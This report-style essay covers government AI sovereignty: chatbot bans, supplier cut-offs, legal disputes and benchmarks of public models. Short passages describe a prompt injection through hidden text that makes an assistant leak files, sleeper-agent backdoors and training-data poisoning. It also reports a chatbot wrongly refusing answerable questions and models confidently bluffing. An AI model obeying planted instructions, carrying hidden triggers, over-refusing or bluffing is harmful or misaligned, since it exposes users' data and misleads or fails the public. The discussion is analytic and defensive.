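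Staff used online tools without approval before chatbots existed, and few people who paste a letter into a translation tool think of it as disclosing a file. In Sweden, staff of the social insurance agency may face a criminal case for disclosing sensitive personal data by using Google Translate. The agency's disciplinary board referred the matter to a prosecutor, according to *Använde Google Translate på jobbet* (Green, 2026).

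#### Sweden blocks ChatGPT and Claude

On 26 October 2026 Sweden's Government Offices, which comprise the prime minister's office and the ministries, blocked ChatGPT and Claude on work computers. The ban covered the browser versions, according to Euronews' *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here's why* (2026). Anyone who tries to open them is redirected to Microsoft Copilot.

The government explained the ban in an intranet message, which Swedish Radio obtained and reported three days beforehand. In it, the digitalisation director, Mikael Wettercrantz, wrote that using AI services without an agreement could have "consequences for our information security" (Dagens PS's *Regeringskansliet uppges spärra AI-tjänster* (2026)). Some staff had been using chatbots from companies that had no contract with the government to protect what staff typed. The government had approved Copilot after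 a risk assessment and extra safeguards (Il Post's *Il governo svedese ha bloccato l'accesso ad alcuni servizi di intelligenza artificiale* (2026)). It did not publish details of the safeguards. Microsoft also has a specific agreement with the government, according to Закон і Бізнес's *Небезпечний ШІ* (2026).

So Sweden objected to the missing contract, not to American companies. *Švédská vláda blokuje ChatGPT a Claude na služebních počítačích* (Dolejš, 2026) reports that some staff can still use ChatGPT and Claude through a separate platform called Intric. The tax agency has imposed similar blocks, and an audit at the transport agency found that staff had entered sensitive information into ten AI tools.

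Sweden moved its officials from the consumer chatbot to the business contract, judged by the four routes. This greatly improves control over who may keep and reuse their text, but barely changes which foreign authorities could demand it. *En molnpolicy för Sverige*, the government's cloud policy, says that dependence on suppliers from outside the EU has strategic consequences and that Swedish digital sovereignty must increase. The block is compatible with that policy if the policy is a long-term aim and the block an urgent repair, but in the meantime the block increases Sweden's use of Microsoft. It also doesn't stop officials who find Copilot worse than ChatGPT from using ChatGPT on their private phones.

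Other public bodies trust business contracts less. The European Parliament blocked the AI tools built into its members' work devices because its IT department could not guarantee the security of uploaded data, and it counted Copilot among the problems (SC Media's *EU Parliament restricts AI tool use over cybersecurity concerns*). *Microsoft Copilot*, a notice from the Swedish city of Gothenburg to its staff, warns that processing in Microsoft's cloud may expose sensitive information despite the company's data protection agreement. The notice adds that many city systems run in a browser, and if an employee opens an AI chat in the same browser, information from those systems can end up with the chat's supplier.

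### Risks inside the government's data centre

When a model runs on government servers, text does not pass through a supplier, so no company can read the lawyer's memo, train on it, keep it for an American lawsuit or surrender it under section 702. This is probably the largest gain available for that memo. Marcovitch also told the inquiry that cloud services expose data more than on-site hosting does.

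The other risks remain. The work of keeping out intruders, controlling what administrators see and deleting old conversations moves from a company with thousands of security staff to a government team that may have a handful. In July 2025 attackers broke into organisations around the world, including government agencies, through a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's program for sharing documents. The flaw affected servers that organisations ran themselves, but not Microsoft's cloud version. The programs that run language models are new and change quickly, so an agency has to install fixes often, which takes longer on an isolated network.

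Insiders pose a different risk when a government runs its own servers. An administrator at OpenAI's data centre has little use for a Dutch settlement memo and may not read Dutch, but an administrator at the ministry's IT organisation may know the people involved, and a newspaper or foreign intelligence service can approach that person. Edward Snowden took his documents from the American intelligence agencies' own networks, which he could access as a contractor. A shared government assistant also gathers in one place what thousands of officials are working on and unsure about. The simplest protection is to store no conversations, or to delete them after a few days, though the agency then has less evidence when it suspects misuse.

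#### Documents that everybody could already open

Document search adds a risk that has little to do with where the model runs. Over the years, ministries accumulate folders that too many people can open. A list of planned redundancies may sit in a directory open to the whole department and stay private only because nobody knows it is there. An assistant that searches by meaning can show it to anyone there who asks about next year's staffing.

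A team that builds its own search tool can increase the risk of exposing confidential files. The tool copies every document into an index, and each copy must keep the original's permissions. If the tool searches the index through one general account, or the team updates permissions only once a month, the assistant can quote files to people who are not allowed to see them. Products such as Copilot avoid this problem by applying the existing folder permissions automatically, but they can still show files to the wrong people if those permissions were set carelessly.

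Texts from outside can also carry instructions aimed at the model. For example, a line of white text in an archived letter might tell the assistant to add the contents of another file to a web address. In 2025 researchers at the security company Aim showed that a single e-mail could make Microsoft's Copilot leak internal data in roughly this way, and Microsoft fixed the service for all its customers at once. A local assistant is vulnerable to the same attack, but without an internet connection it cannot send the data out, which is one of the better reasons for running a model on an isolated network.

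#### Models that remember

Fine-tuning a model on confidential text adds the risk that the model will reproduce that text. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could reproduce passages from its training text, including one person's name, address and telephone number. They generated large amounts of text, selected 1,800 samples that seemed likely to be memorized, and found that about 600 of them repeated training data. GPT-2 was trained on public web pages, but a model that an agency has fine-tuned on its own decisions could reproduce a medical history in the same way.

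A model's weights have no access permissions, so anyone who can query the model may be able to extract text it has memorised. An agency also cannot easily delete one person's letter from the weights, as GPT-NL's team found when it wrote its withdrawal clause. The weights file therefore needs the same protection as the most sensitive letter in the training set, including when the agency wants to share the model with a neighbouring agency. Removing names before training is not always enough, because a rare illness and a small town can together identify a person.

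How serious these problems are depends on the people who run the server. None of the German systems in the ÖFIT survey could handle classified documents, even those on in-house servers. A ministry that can keep its systems patched and its folders in order will protect the settlement memo better on its own server than under any contract with an American company. A ministry that can't may do better with Copilot, if American intelligence is not its main worry, and better still with a certified European host that does the maintenance.

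## Whether a supplier can cut off, change or steer the service

Even if a ministry's text stays confidential, its supplier might withdraw access, change the model without asking, or provide answers that reflect somebody else's priorities. The evidence for these fears varies widely. Suppliers have switched off one person's account, some services of a military unit and, for a few weeks, two entire models, but no American company is publicly known to have cut off a whole allied government. Changes to models are routine. Deliberate steering is the hardest of the three to detect, and what is publicly known about it is fairly mild.

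### The prosecutor's e-mail

On 6 February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The sanctions barred American companies from providing services to Khan. In May the Associated Press reported that he could no longer open his Microsoft e-mail account and had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider, according to JusticeInfo's *Life under sanctions*.

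Microsoft disputes part of this. According to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*, its president, Brad Smith, told journalists that the company had not stopped serving the court. In a statement to Danish media, Microsoft said it had been in touch with the court "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", but did not specify who disconnected Khan. Satariano and Smialek (2025), in the New York Times, reported that Microsoft suspended the account and said it had done so in consultation with the court. A Microsoft witness told British members of parliament that the decision had been the court's and "not Microsoft's". According to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, the company later apologised for an inaccuracy and asked Parliament to correct the record, though it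 maintains that the court decides who has access.

These versions of events would fit together if Microsoft told the court that it could not go on serving Khan, and the court agreed to lose his account to keep the rest. This is a guess, because nobody has published the correspondence. The reason for the closure, an American order against one named person, matters more to a government than who closed the account. The case is more worrying for individual officials whose work might anger an American president than for institutions, because it does not show that Washington can or would switch off a whole institution's e-mail. The United States has since sanctioned several of the court's judges. Microsoft told the New York Times that it had changed its policy after the episode.

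The British and French governments drew different conclusions. A member of the House of Lords asked the British government how it would stop foreign companies from unexpectedly withdrawing software from public bodies. In its July 2025 reply, the government noted that Microsoft strongly denied blocking the account (Parallel Parliament, *Public Sector*, 2025). In May 2026, David Amiel, the French minister responsible for the civil service, told the National Assembly that the sanctions on the court were among the reasons for a "désintoxication" (detoxification) from foreign technology (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 46*, 2026).

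Microsoft has also withdrawn services from part of a government on its own initiative. In September 2025 it disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that the unit used Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. An outside investigation found evidence for parts of that reporting, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up*. The ministry had accepted the acceptable-use policy that applies to all Microsoft customers, which forbids mass surveillance of civilians. A state that buys from Microsoft accepts that the company can withdraw services in this way, though many people will approve of its decision in this case.

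### Nineteen days without Fable

The clearest case involving language models is Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, three days after their release. The US Commerce Department had used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. It also covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's own employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* reports that the government did not demand a general shutdown. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company shut the models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

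Officials feared that users could get around the models' safeguards. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that the export-control order confused many AI and cybersecurity specialists, who asked what made these two models uniquely risky. After two weeks the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were available again the next day.

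The American government can cut foreign ministries off from a commercial model overnight, without accusing them of anything. The damage was small this time, because few customers can have come to depend on models that were three days old, and the order did not cover Anthropic's earlier models. American customers also lost access, which probably gave both sides a reason to settle quickly. They may not have that reason next time. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls to establish their users' nationality. A company with such controls could cut off only its foreign customers.

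Some models are not for sale to most governments. Anthropic had restricted its Mythos models to a small group of cybersecurity partners since April, and the public version, Fable 5, came with hard limits on questions about cybersecurity and biology (Cabili (2026), in *Anthropic is releasing a public version of its Mythos AI model*). A ministry that wants the strongest model to find holes in its own software may therefore be unable to buy it. This weakens the argument that buying gives a government the best technology, at least for work where that technology is most dangerous.

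### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

In a dispute with Anthropic over contract terms, the American defence department, now named the Department of War, has argued that a supplier's influence over its own model is a security risk. Anthropic had loosened its rules for national security customers, but its contracts still ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, directed the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared its model, Claude, a supply-chain risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor.

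The maker of a language model keeps shaping it after the sale, by training new versions and adding safeguards that block some requests. A company that objects to how an army uses its model could, in theory, make the model work worse for that army. The government used this argument to treat a dispute over contract terms as a supply-chain risk, a term that usually refers to spying or sabotage. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington accepted the argument by two votes to one, and held that the department had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude as a national-security risk. At the hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority had suggested that AI's unpredictability and the department's lack of trust in the vendor were reason enough (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)).

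A few weeks earlier, a federal court in California had reached the opposite result in a case about a parallel designation under a different law. It found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and had no genuine fear of sabotage, and it called the government's file of reasons "slim" (US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026)). Anthropic also pointed out that the department was contradicting itself by wanting the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while banning other contractors from using it, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

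On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had itself described the threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

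The ruling is weak evidence that suppliers sabotage their customers. The majority asked mainly whether Hegseth had stayed within his legal authority, and nobody showed that Anthropic had altered Claude to thwart the department. But the premise that a supplier keeps influence over its model is correct, and it matters more for other countries. A Dutch or Korean ministry has far less leverage over Anthropic than the Pentagon does, so if the Pentagon cannot accept that influence, a foreign defence ministry has at least as much reason to worry. The premise matters much less for an office that summarises planning objections.

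### Changes under the same name

Most changes to models have no political motive, but the routine retirement of an old version can still disrupt ordinary work. Suppose a town uses a model to sort residents' complaints into noise, rubbish and parking. If the supplier replaces the model with a version that files some rubbish complaints under noise, the town can no longer compare this year's figures with last year's, even though it changed nothing itself.

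A supplier can also change the service without replacing the model, by rewriting the model's standing instructions, tightening the filters that block certain requests, or altering what a subscription includes. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it told subscribers that the model would leave their plans after two weeks and that they would then have to pay for it by use until there was enough capacity, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026). The controls behind the June shutdown ended after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards and cooperate more closely with the American government, MeriTalk reported. Foreign customers got back a model with the same name but stricter safeguards, which Anthropic and the American government had negotiated without them.

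A dedicated instance or a ministry's own copy of the weights avoids such surprises, and contract terms on notice and exit help other customers. Any department can protect itself cheaply by keeping a few hundred real cases with approved answers and testing every new version on them before switching. This requires access to both the old and new versions for a few weeks, which is worth asking for in a contract. Departments that use a shared government platform such as Vlam should ask for the same overlap.

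### What a state with its own weights still depends on

On 20 July 2026, less than three weeks after Fable 5 came back, South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, announced a security model for the public sector. Developers would fine-tune models that Korea already has on security data and examples of software weaknesses, to find such weaknesses in government systems (Lee (2026), in *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*). Bae wanted public bodies to start using the model by the end of the year, and planned to decide later whether private companies could use it.

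Cybersecurity is a sensible choice of subject because it is where American suppliers restrict their models most. Bae expects governments to tighten their control over the strongest models, which he compares to nuclear weapons. He thinks the United States has already moved from open models towards closed ones and that China could follow. If he is right, Singapore, Germany and Korea, which adapt open models, could have fewer to choose from.

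Bae also acknowledged that a model comparable to Mythos would need about 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors, and that the hardware alone would cost roughly 3.5 trillion won ($2.37 billion). Korean developers now get state support worth about 500 to 735 processors. The government has not decided whether to spend the money, and if it does, most of it would go to an American company.

Every national model discussed here still depends on suppliers. Lu and colleagues advise governments to spread their risk across suppliers of software, processors, expertise and energy, but there are few alternatives to Nvidia's processors. Software is easier because anyone can keep copies of the open-source programs that run models, though the drivers for Nvidia's processors come from Nvidia. Electricity comes through a domestic grid. Staff who can keep the system running are harder to hold in reserve than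 any of these.

How much this matters depends on how long a cut-off lasts. The table shows what would probably happen if American companies had to stop serving a European ministry.

| Arrangement | On the first day | After a year or two |
|---|---|---|
| American chatbot service | The assistant stops | The ministry has moved to another supplier |
| Open model on rented American machines | The assistant stops until staff install the weights elsewhere | It runs on another host |
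| American model on disconnected servers | The assistant keeps running | It gets no security fixes or new versions |
| Downloaded or national model on the ministry's own machines | The assistant keeps running | The model is older, and spare processors are hard to find |

A government that holds a model's weights can keep running the model after a supplier cuts off service, though it will gradually become outdated. This helps a great deal in a dispute that lasts three weeks, like the one over Fable 5, but less in one that lasts five years. Training a model from scratch gives more protection than downloading one only if other developers stop publishing their weights.

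In a real cut-off, losing the assistant may not be the ministry's biggest problem. The French state's purchasing department found that twelve of its fifteen most critical dependencies were digital. Its list includes servers, network equipment, workstations and cybersecurity software as well as AI. About 90 per cent of the state's spending on office software goes to companies outside Europe, above all Microsoft. Officials could have a working French model but no working laptops to use it on. Amiel told the inquiry that anyone who promises an immediate and painless exit is telling stories. DINUM has begun by testing the free operating system Linux on its own workstations.

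### Answers with someone else's priorities

Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told Coda Story that every model encodes values and that the cultural stereotypes in most of them are "very, very American". Much of this is a by-product of who wrote the training text. Tests of cultural fit are needed to show how much it affects Dutch or Korean office work.

Suppliers also deliberately steer their models in ways that users rarely see. Claude's standing instructions, which Willison reproduced in August 2026, direct it to confirm that the June shutdown happened and to treat the export controls like any other political topic, with a fair account and no personal opinions. Few people would object to that, but a company has still decided how its product discusses a dispute between that company and its government, and another company could decide differently.

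#### Behaviour hidden in the weights

A sleeper agent, a model that hides harmful behaviour behind a trigger, would be worse than a slanted model. The developer could plant the behaviour, and so could someone who tampered with the training data. Testers cannot read the behaviour from the model's weights, so they would find it only by happening on the trigger. Researchers at Anthropic built such models in 2024 and found that ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Nobody has publicly shown that the developer of a widely used model planted such behaviour.

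Outsiders can still influence a model that a government trains itself on web pages, because anyone can put text on the web. Later research found that a fairly small number of planted documents can be enough to change a model's behaviour, even for larger models. Small languages are especially exposed because there is so little other text to dilute the bad material. Kayser-Bril describes how enthusiasts filled the Greenlandic Wikipedia for years with gibberish from poor translation tools, spoiling one of the few collections of text in the language. They meant no harm, but someone could have done the same deliberately.

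GPT-NL's developers are less exposed to tampered training data than most, because they used newspapers and council papers, which are harder to tamper with than the open web pages they also used. Training a model domestically therefore reduces the number of people a state has to trust. It also gives the state records of the training data, which it can check if something suspicious turns up later.

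### When the state does the steering

Another worry is that the government itself could steer the service. Amiel told the inquiry that France should choose an AI that fits its interests, values and needs rather than put up with one it does not want. That is unobjectionable for an assistant that drafts officials' letters, but if citizens use the same system to ask about pensions, police powers or an election, the people who adjust the model also change what the public reads.

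Governments have shaped language for political ends before. In the 1930s, Kayser-Bril writes, Moscow required every language in the Soviet Union to use Cyrillic script. Kayser-Bril also reports that a model fluent in Romani, which no government funded, raised fears that the police would use it to eavesdrop on Roma people. Spain may fund Catalan and Basque resources partly to outdo regional governments that want independence. Coda Story describes Chinese models as national almost by default, because they learn from an internet that the Communist Party heavily influences.

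Steering in a democracy would probably be subtler. An official could leave a critical court ruling out of the documents that a benefits chatbot searches, or add a standing instruction to mention mediation before appeals. The Tony Blair Institute's Benedict Macon-Cooney suggested to Coda Story a "policy AI" trained on decades of government policy papers. Such a model would save work, but it would also tend to describe problems as past governments did. Governments already choose what goes on their websites, where everyone can see the pages and a newspaper can compare today's version with last month's. Changes to a chatbot would be harder to notice because each answer appears on one person's screen.

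Openness helps with part of this, since outsiders can test a model like Apertus for bias. But they can't learn from the published weights what standing instructions, filters and document collections a ministry adds when it puts the model into service. To let others check those, the ministry would have to publish them too, with a dated record of each change. This takes little work, and attackers would learn something about the filters but not much else.

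Independent governance is about who makes the choices. Apertus's charter of values came from university researchers, so a minister who dislikes an answer cannot simply order a different one. GPT-NL's planned Content Board would give text suppliers a say, which would protect publishers more than readers. Ariane, the authority France is creating to run the state's digital systems and AI, is part of the administration, which suits a tool for officials. A public chatbot would be better run by a body with its own budget and members on fixed terms, like those some countries have for public broadcasters or statistics offices, though governments have found ways to put pressure on those too. Sharing a model between countries makes it harder for one government to control but creates new disputes. Luccioni asked, for example, what would happen if the data for a European model turned out to be 13 per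 cent Basque and 21 per cent Finnish.

A state that owns its model also has no supplier that can restrict how it uses the model. Companies have imposed such limits on governments, as Anthropic did by banning mass surveillance of Americans and Microsoft did by acting against the Israeli unit. Companies protect citizens' rights poorly, because nobody elected them and they can change their terms. But a ministry that runs its own model faces no such limit unless parliament passes one into law and a court or regulator can inspect how the ministry uses the model. Citizens keep some protection if they don't have to use the state's chatbot and can compare it with others.

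## Whether public models are good enough for government work

A state gains little from full control of its assistant if officials find the answers poor and go back to ChatGPT. GPT-NL's makers say a public model only has to be useful, while people who favour buying commercial models say officials need the best tool on the market. Each could be right about different work, since a model that is bad at advanced mathematics may still write a good reply to a complaint about a broken street lamp. Researchers have tested some kinds of government work much more thoroughly than others, and the fullest comparison concerns a chatbot that answers citizens' questions from official web pages.

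### Answering from official pages

Portugal's government portal, gov.pt, has had a chatbot since January 2025. It covers more than 2,300 public services, from passports to registering a newborn, and a large technology company supplies it. Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026) built an alternative at the University of Lisbon that runs on local machines. They compared the two chatbots in *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*.

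The team built its model, Gervásio 70B, by continuing to pre-train Meta's Llama 3.3 on Portuguese text. They compressed it to fit into about 48 gigabytes of graphics memory and copied the portal's pages into a searchable collection. For each question, the software finds up to ten related titles and has the model check whether the question concerns public services. If it does, the software gives the model up to three relevant pages to use in its answer. Otherwise, the model replies that the question is outside its field.

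To test the system, the researchers chose 125 passages from the portal and wrote a question that each one answers. They added 12 off-topic questions, such as one about a recipe for codfish, and nine trickier ones, such as how to claim back the cost of a tarot reading. Google's Gemini reworded all 146 in a chattier style, and the researchers corrected the new versions, which brought the total to 292. They typed every question in by hand because the official chatbot accepts them only through its web page. Llama 3.3 compared each answer with the original passage and scored the similarity in meaning from 0 to 5.

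| System | Short questions | Wordy questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B with document search | 4.14 | 3.97 |
| Official gov.pt chatbot | 4.02 | 4.01 |
| Gervásio 70B alone | 3.53 | 3.55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B alone | 3.29 | 3.45 |
| Gervásio 8B with document search | 2.84 | 2.70 |
| Gervásio 8B alone | 2.56 | 2.48 |

The local system and the official one perform almost equally well. Document search added about 0.6 points to the large model's score on short questions, while the extra Portuguese training added about 0.2. The small model performed poorly even when given the right pages. Branco and colleagues did not test the original Llama with document search, so their experiment does not show whether a government needs a Portuguese version or could simply install Llama.

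The result calls for caution because the researchers built the winner and wrote the questions. Every answerable question had its answer on a page that their search covered, which won't be true of everything citizens ask. The judge was also the model they had adapted to make Gervásio, and a language model may favour text that resembles its own. I expect this mattered less here than in an open contest, because the judge compared each answer with a fixed passage, but having people mark a few dozen answers would have settled the question. However, ARTE, the state agency responsible for the official chatbot, was a partner in the research, so the team had little reason to make that chatbot look bad.

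The local system's main fault was excessive caution. It wrongly rejected about 6 per cent of the answerable questions (roughly 15) as outside its field, and each scored zero. Branco and colleagues point out that this caution protects the reputation of the public body behind the chatbot. But it may lead citizens to conclude that the service doesn't exist. The system also let through about six of the 42 questions it should have rejected.

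A separate test used 61 requests that a government chatbot should refuse, such as telling a dirty joke or diagnosing the user with depression. The local system refused 60 of them and the official one refused all 61.

The large model did less well in the load test. On ten Nvidia processors running two copies of it, 95 per cent of requests for 100 tokens (about 75 words) finished within 30 seconds when 100 people used it at once. With 500 people, that rose to 89 seconds. An explanation of a pension rule can easily be three times as long, so people would wait for minutes at busy times. The small model took only 15 seconds with 500 people, but its answers are poor. More machines would shorten the wait, and a popular national service would need them.

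#### New York's chatbot ran on Microsoft's service

New York City's failed chatbot for business owners ran on Microsoft's Azure AI services, although Lu and colleagues describe it as the city's own. The city launched it in October 2023, with answers drawn from more than 2,000 of its own web pages. This is roughly the setup Lu and colleagues recommend instead of a government's own model, a commercial model with controlled search.

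In March 2024 the American news site The Markup reported that New York City's chatbot told landlords they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers and told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips. Both are illegal in New York. The chatbot used a Microsoft model, so the case is no evidence that public models fail. It is not good evidence against Microsoft's model either, because the public does not know whether the chatbot's search found the wrong pages or the model misread the right ones. Whoever had made the model, the city could have caught such answers by having its lawyers test the chatbot with a hundred common questions before launch.

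The two chatbots also failed in different ways. Someone whose question Gervásio wrongly refuses can phone the office, but an employer who follows the New York chatbot's advice on tips breaks the law. A public body should probably accept a few more refusals to avoid advice like that.

### Drafting and summarising

Officials mostly use chatbots to produce text. In the French trial of 10,000 licences, about 71 per cent of uses were for writing, summarising, correcting or translating, and only 28 per cent were for information or advice. The assistant ran on a Mistral model, so the trial did not test a state-trained model.

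Three-quarters of the testers DITP surveyed at the economy and finance ministries and the justice ministry found the assistant useful for their job. About 56 per cent said they used foreign tools such as ChatGPT less often at work because of it, but 57 per cent said other AI tools met their needs better. One tester rated ChatGPT better and found the assistant's answers sometimes short and thin.

These two figures are compatible, because many officials will accept a somewhat weaker tool if it is approved and easy to access. That matters a great deal to a government that mainly wants to keep its text out of foreign chatbots. But "less often" does not mean never, and the officials were describing their own behaviour to their own administration. The testers were also unusual, since 86 per cent belonged to the top grade of the civil service and only a fifth were beginners with generative AI. At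 the finance ministries, the number of respondents fell from 1,359 for the first questionnaire to 465 for the last, and people who had lost interest in the assistant probably stopped answering first.

DITP also timed 33 officials over three sessions. Each summarised a six-page document and answered a chain of e-mails, doing one task with the assistant and the other without it. Two independent markers graded the results out of 20.

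| Task | Time without | Time with | Mark without | Mark with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to e-mails | 21 min | 19 min | 14.1 | 15.1 |
| Summary of a document | 33 min | 28 min | 14.2 | 15.4 |

Those are small gains, and since different people did each task with and without help, a few fast writers in one group could explain a two-minute difference. DITP warns against generalising from about 30 volunteers in an artificial setting. Nobody in the sessions used ChatGPT, so they don't show how the French assistant compares with it. Even so, 89 per cent of the officials who summarised the document unaided thought AI would have saved them time. One manager doubted that AI saves managers any time, since they have to check everything.

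#### Thirty models in Dutch

The best source for a direct comparison between models is the City of Amsterdam, which wanted to help its departments choose. Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026), in *From Values to Benchmarks*, ran about 30 models through Dutch tests, including rewriting complicated sentences from the city's communications in plain language and summarising news articles. They converted the results into marks from 1 to 5 because the staff they interviewed could not tell what a raw test score meant for their work. These are the marks for six of the models.

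| Model | Facts | Admitting limits | Plain language | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B (Swiss, public) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| EuroLLM 22B (European, public) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Qwen3 32B (Chinese, open-weight) | 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Apertus scored far higher than GPT-5 on summaries, a result that is hard to take at face value because the scores depend on how closely a summary resembles a reference text. A good summary written differently loses points. Samson and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning or turned it down as far as possible, which handicaps GPT-5 more than a model without it. Nearly every model can probably shorten or simplify a short Dutch text well enough that these tests can't separate them, so the results give little reason to prefer a commercial model for such work.

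#### What is known about GPT-NL

Amsterdam did not test GPT-NL. The model's team uses EuroEval, a public set of tests for European languages, and corrects for the parts that suit Dutch badly, but TNO's progress report gives no scores. Lensink told developers in Eindhoven in April 2026 that the model did well at summarising, and at answering from documents when given enough context, but that its plain-language rewriting still needed work and it could struggle without clear instructions (IO+'s *GPT-NL opens up* (2026)). She was aiming for the level of earlier widely used models.

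Two of the pilots test these skills. One involves Gem, a virtual assistant that 27 municipalities, including Utrecht and Rotterdam, offer to about 2.8 million residents. Gem had no generative AI before the trial, which limited what it could do and made it relatively expensive to maintain, according to Digital Government's *AI model GPT-NL to start trial with virtual assistant Gem* (2026). GPT-NL therefore has to improve on an older kind of chatbot, which is a fairly low standard.

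The second pilot is harder. HIP is an assistant that helps officials write plain-language letters about matters such as debts and benefits, and the team is comparing GPT-NL with the best model that HIP uses now. Lensink named this skill as unfinished, and competitors are strong at it. In the Amsterdam tests, even GEITje 7B Ultra, a small model that a single developer had adapted to Dutch, got full marks for plain language.

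Computer Weekly reported in the spring that the pilots would run for three to six months, and ICTU, the public IT organisation that runs the Gem trial, promised details for the autumn. No results from either pilot appear to have come out by early December. Public projects often report late, so this isn't evidence of failure, but it means the case for GPT-NL's usefulness still depends on its makers' claims.

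### Facts from memory, and admitting ignorance

The models differ much more when they have to answer without documents. In Amsterdam, Apertus scored 2 for facts and GPT-5 scored 4, on translated tests of general knowledge, common-sense reasoning and resistance to popular misconceptions. The testers ran a compressed version of Apertus to save memory, which may have lowered its score slightly. The two models came out within a month of each other in 2025, so age doesn't explain the difference.

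Amsterdam's experts also said that a model may fail to answer, as long as it admits this. Samson and colleagues therefore wrote 530 Dutch prompts that a model ought to question or decline, for instance because they make a false assumption or leave out necessary information. GPT-5 did so for 14 per cent of them, compared with 43 per cent for GPT-4o, 41 per cent for the open-weight Mistral Small and a similar share for Apertus. Samson and colleagues suggest that developers have trained newer models to seem helpful, which rewards confident answers. They think a model that knows a lot but rarely admits ignorance could be more dangerous to a government than one that is only moderately good at both answering and admitting ignorance.

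I am less sure of that ranking, because a model with more factual knowledge also has fewer occasions to bluff. But even the better models bluffed on more than half of these prompts, so an official should not rely on any model's memory for a resident's rights. If the official includes the relevant rules in the prompt, the model's factual knowledge matters less, and so does Apertus's weakness.

Apertus also did well in simulated hiring decisions in which Samson and colleagues changed an applicant's sex or country of origin. Its decisions did not differ measurably by either, while GPT-5's differed by up to nine percentage points by country of origin. Equal treatment is an advantage for a public employer, though a weak model that can't tell candidates apart will also treat them equally. The researchers ask whether good results on such tests carry over to work like processing benefits, which is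 not yet known.

### Knowing the country

Supporters of national models also expect them to know their own country better. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, Seoul National University, 2025) tested this with ten models and six languages. Each language had 100 to 227 multiple-choice questions, mostly from citizenship tests, school exams and civil service exams. A typical question asks which of four festivals was not a major holiday in Joseon-dynasty Korea.

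| Language of the questions | Local or regional model | Its score | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Qwen2-72B (Alibaba) | 85% | 82% |
| French | Mistral-123B | 95% | 98% |
| Korean | HyperClovaX (Naver) | 72% | 88% |
| Thai | Typhoon-Llama3-8B (SCBX) | 46% | 73% |
| Norwegian | Nordic-Llama3-8B (AI Sweden) | 61% | 95% |

Only the Chinese model beat the American one. Size explains part of this, since the Thai and Nordic models have just 8 billion weights. But their developers adapted both from Meta's Llama3-8B, which is the same size and scored about one point higher than the Thai model in Thai and the Nordic model in Norwegian. The Norwegian comparison is also a little unfair, because a Swedish institute made the model for several Nordic languages.

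Fifteen native speakers then rated answers to questions about manners and customs, and continuations of a famous novel from each country, without knowing which model had written them. GPT-4o scored best or close to best almost everywhere. One exception was the Korean novel, where the raters gave HyperClovaX 4.7 out of 5 for cultural fit and GPT-4o 4.3. With so few raters, that difference is weak evidence at most.

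The models in the study date from about 2024, and none of them was GPT-NL, Apertus or SEA-LION. The Lisbon team's improvement on Llama also shows that adaptation can work better than it did for Typhoon. Chae and colleagues don't dismiss homegrown models either. Llama3-8B, which did not officially support Korean, got only 38 per cent of the Korean questions right and wrote Korean that native speakers found unnatural. Local training makes a large difference when the alternative handles the language this poorly. But the best commercial models already handle Dutch, French and Korean well, and Ledoux-Beaugrand's complaint about Dutch concerned missed context rather than bad Dutch.

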